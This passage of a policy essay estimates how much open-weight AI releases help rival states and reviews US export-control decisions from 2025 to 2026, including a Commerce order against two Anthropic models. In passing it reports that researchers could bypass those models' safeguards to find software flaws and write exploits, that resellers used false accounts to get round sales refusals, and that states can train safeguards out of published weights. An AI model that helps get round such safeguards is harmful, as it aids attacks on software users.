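The high figure of 19 months assumes that open releases stop and that the state can use the model for two-thirds of its purposes. The low figure of 0.8 months assumes a five-month wait and that the state can use the model for a sixth of its purposes. In the central estimate, the state gains slightly less than China because it can do less with the model. Comparing the release with the state's own five-year training effort would give 60 ÷ 3, or 20 months, nearly seven times the central figure.

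The average across all uses understates what the state's hackers could gain. Hacking needs few chips, so w is close to 1 for a state with skilled hackers, and a frontier release could give them better tools five to nine months early. Some powerful tools are already free to download. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

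## How governments have weighed the question in practice

Officials seldom publish an estimate of what a model is worth to a rival, but each decision about whether to restrict a model implies one, because it depends on what they think the rival could get elsewhere. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote that nobody knew how much open models added to rivals' military research. Six months later, another agency in the Commerce Department had to decide which models to keep from rivals despite that uncertainty.

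### The January 2025 rule

On 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, announced the first controls on model weights. Companies would need a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, with exceptions for allies. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS said it feared that such models would help hostile actors with military and intelligence work, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and mass surveillance.

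The control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 calculations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) puts this threshold at roughly twice the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the control affected no existing model.

In *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), BIS listed two exemptions from the control: published weights, and the weights of any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if the closed model's training had passed the threshold.

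The exemption for weaker closed models explicitly reflects a judgement that open models can substitute for them. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on LessWrong, quotes BIS as saying that anyone threatening American security would have "no incentive to divert" such weights. LessWrong's filter rejected the post for relying on AI writing, so its quotations need checking, but this one is consistent with the exemption. The reasoning is nearly right, since a rival that can download a better model gains little from a weaker one. However, the weaker model may still be better at some tasks, as Ergo is compared with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

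BIS was less successful at measuring which model was weaker, because it used training compute as a stand-in for performance. Perkins Coie explains that a closed model was exempt if it was trained with fewer calculations than the minimum needed to match the best open model. This test fails when some developers train much more efficiently than others. Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model trained with 5 × 10^25 calculations, and an American company uses 2 × 10^26 to train a closed model that turns out slightly worse. The American model stays under export control even though China already has a better one.

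Differences of that size already existed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 calculations, and that DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb (6 × parameters × tokens), training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations, less than a tenth of Llama's total, though the two models are of roughly the same class.

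BIS exempted published weights on a more general judgement, which Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) describes as the government's "present assessment" of the balance of risks and benefits. That assessment was reasonable for China in January 2025. The largest leading open model was well below the threshold, and DeepSeek published R1 a week after the rule.

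But the exemption had no upper limit. A company would have needed a licence to send a model's weights privately to a customer in Brazil, but not to publish the same weights, even if the model was far ahead of anything in China. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out that the threshold for licensing closed models would also rise as companies published stronger open ones. BIS was right to take earlier releases as given when it judged a closed model, but it had no way to consider what a rival would gain from the open releases that raised the threshold.

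The law may partly explain the exemption. American export rules already left published technology uncontrolled, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions would be hard to defend in court because the Constitution protects computer code as speech. The exemption is therefore only partial evidence of what officials thought open weights were worth to China.

The rule's caps on computing clusters also suggest how long a lead BIS wanted to protect. They limited the size of the clusters that approved companies could build in countries that were neither close allies nor under an arms embargo. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) reports that BIS set the caps about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. If a year's lead was enough, publishing a model more than a year behind the frontier would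 do the United States little harm, while publishing one at the frontier would eliminate its lead. The comparison is loose, because the caps applied to chips in third countries and a year's lag in chips may not produce a year's lag in models.

No company ever had to comply with the control on weights. The rule took effect on the day BIS announced it, but companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, BIS began to rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Trump administration said it did so because the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies, which are concerns about the rule's effects at home, not about what the weights would have been worth to China.

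### The 2025 Action Plan

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan supported American open models, partly because they could become global standards for business and research. This reasoning concerned third countries, which would presumably build on Chinese models if they had no good American ones. The plan left open what China itself would gain from an American release.

Judging by the estimate for gpt-oss-120b, published the following month, China would have gained very little at the time. The same support would be harder to justify for a frontier model such as GPT-5, which China took more than eight months to match.

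### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order led Anthropic to switch both models off worldwide. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company reportedly prompted the order by warning officials that researchers could get round the models' safeguards and use them to find unknown software flaws and write working exploits.

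The department cited its power over emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It also cited an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services. Export rules apply that second ground to particular countries, including China and Russia. In issuing the order, the department therefore assumed that a Chinese intelligence service could get something from these models that it could not get elsewhere.

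Anthropic disagreed, saying the weaknesses were minor and common to other AI models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, similarly argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere.

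Whether substitutes were available depends on the use. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 the day after the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call this the market's reply. GLM-5.2 was a fair substitute for a foreign programmer who had lost Fable 5, but a poor one for a Chinese hacking unit, since it was four to seven months behind closed models on AISI's hacking tests. The order also did not immediately speed up Chinese research. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before 12 June, so the order can have affected only when and how the company launched it.

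Other American services were closer substitutes. If Anthropic was right that its competitors' models had the same weaknesses, an order against Anthropic alone left Chinese intelligence with several alternatives. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the government soon extended the restrictions to one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to restrict every foreigner's access on grounds that concern only a few countries. There was a practical case for a worldwide order, because resellers were using thousands of false accounts to get round Anthropic's existing refusal to sell Claude in China. But the order also cut off people who had no access to an equally good AI model, and Commey's model predicts that they lose the most when an AI model is withheld. On 26 June, the department exempted a group of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic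 said it could again supply American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. The eighteen-day delay was short compared with the five to nine months that China would probably need to match a frontier model in hacking. Any lasting effect must have come from the safeguards, which reduce what a foreign user can get from the models.

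Neither step would work on published weights, because nobody can switch them off and a state can train the safeguards away. If officials thought that access through Anthropic's own service was dangerous enough to stop, they should consider the same models even more valuable to China if their weights were published. But the order may not have been only a judgement about China. Just Security notes speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February.

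An executive order of 2 June had already set up a gentler approach, which Graylin and Rosenwasser summarise as a voluntary 30-day cyber review before release. Suppose trusted defenders could use a new model during those 30 days, and that without the release China would wait seven months on average for an equivalent. By Commey's formula, a defender who takes two months on average to put protection in place would finish in time in 37% of cases, and one who takes six months would in 14%. A month therefore helps the quickest defenders but is too short for most.

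Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that denial fails more generally, because China's gap with the United States narrowed during three years of chip controls. But the relevant comparison is with how much the gap would have narrowed without the controls. It might have closed faster if Chinese laboratories had been able to buy all the chips they wanted.

Their point about other countries is more persuasive. A government that sees a service cut off overnight has a reason to prefer weights it can keep. They report that in late 2024 Chinese open models made up under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, and that by 2026 they accounted for about 61% of usage among the top models. But most of that growth must have come before the June order, so price and quality probably explain more of it than fear of losing access.

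### China's discussion of restrictions

China has had the same worry about its own models. In July 2026, Reuters reported that the country's Commerce Ministry had discussed curbing overseas access to the most advanced ones. If the aim was to stop the United States from gaining a capability it lacked, the premise was wrong for most uses, because American companies already had better closed models. Among American companies, a curb would mainly hurt smaller ones such as Cursor and Thinking Machines, which used Kimi models to build their own.

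Chinese restrictions would matter more to states without strong laboratories and would make American releases more valuable to them. The earlier estimate for Fable 5.2 assumed a 90% chance that someone else would publish an equivalent. If Chinese restrictions cut that chance to 50%, the expected wait would rise from about 9 months to 17.5. A state that could use the model for a third of its purposes would then gain almost 6 months instead of 3.

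The discussion did not prevent Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in early November.

### The industry letters and the replies

American officials angry about distillation soon began to object to open models themselves. Some suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, according to Tech Policy Press. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations replied with a letter opposing broad restrictions.

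The industry campaign ran through July and August. In August, Microsoft (2026) published a letter that also appears on Nvidia's website as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The letter makes three main arguments. The first is that the United States will win by spreading AI through factories, hospitals, farms and small businesses. The second is that open weights lower costs by creating competition among makers of models, chips and applications. The third is that customers who hold the weights keep control of their data and do not depend on a single provider. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents out computing power, so both can profit from open models whoever makes them.

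These arguments concern benefits to the United States, and the first could even count against American releases. If countries gain power by spreading AI through their economies, a free American model helps Chinese factories too. The argument still holds because Chinese factories can already use Kimi or DeepSeek, so an American model of similar quality adds little. It would be weaker for a model as far ahead of those as Fable 5.2.

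Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, raised a different objection in response to Kimi. The International Center for Law & Economics quotes him as calling open models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. If he is right, a release narrows the leader's advantage both by helping the follower and by slowing the leader, and an estimate of the rival's own gain includes only the first effect.

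The centre replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. Spending figures also give Ball's claim little support so far. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect the largest AI companies to spend about $725 billion on infrastructure in 2026, although the companies might have spent more without competition from open models. Keeping American weights private would not remove competition from Chinese open models.

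The strongest reply to the letters, from Tech Policy Press, agrees that banning open models would be "a terrible idea" but says the campaign "overshot its mark", because it does not follow that open models should be exempt from duties to reduce risk. It argues that developers of both open and closed models should have to bring foreseeable risks down to an acceptable level.

Such a duty would help in judging a model's strategic value if it made developers compare the model with existing ones before deciding whether to publish it. OpenAI made this comparison voluntarily for gpt-oss-120b and found little added risk in biology. A developer planning to publish a frontier model might find that its model was many months ahead of existing ones. Built-in safeguards would not stop a rival state from benefiting from that advance, so the developer would have to delay publication or keep the weights private.
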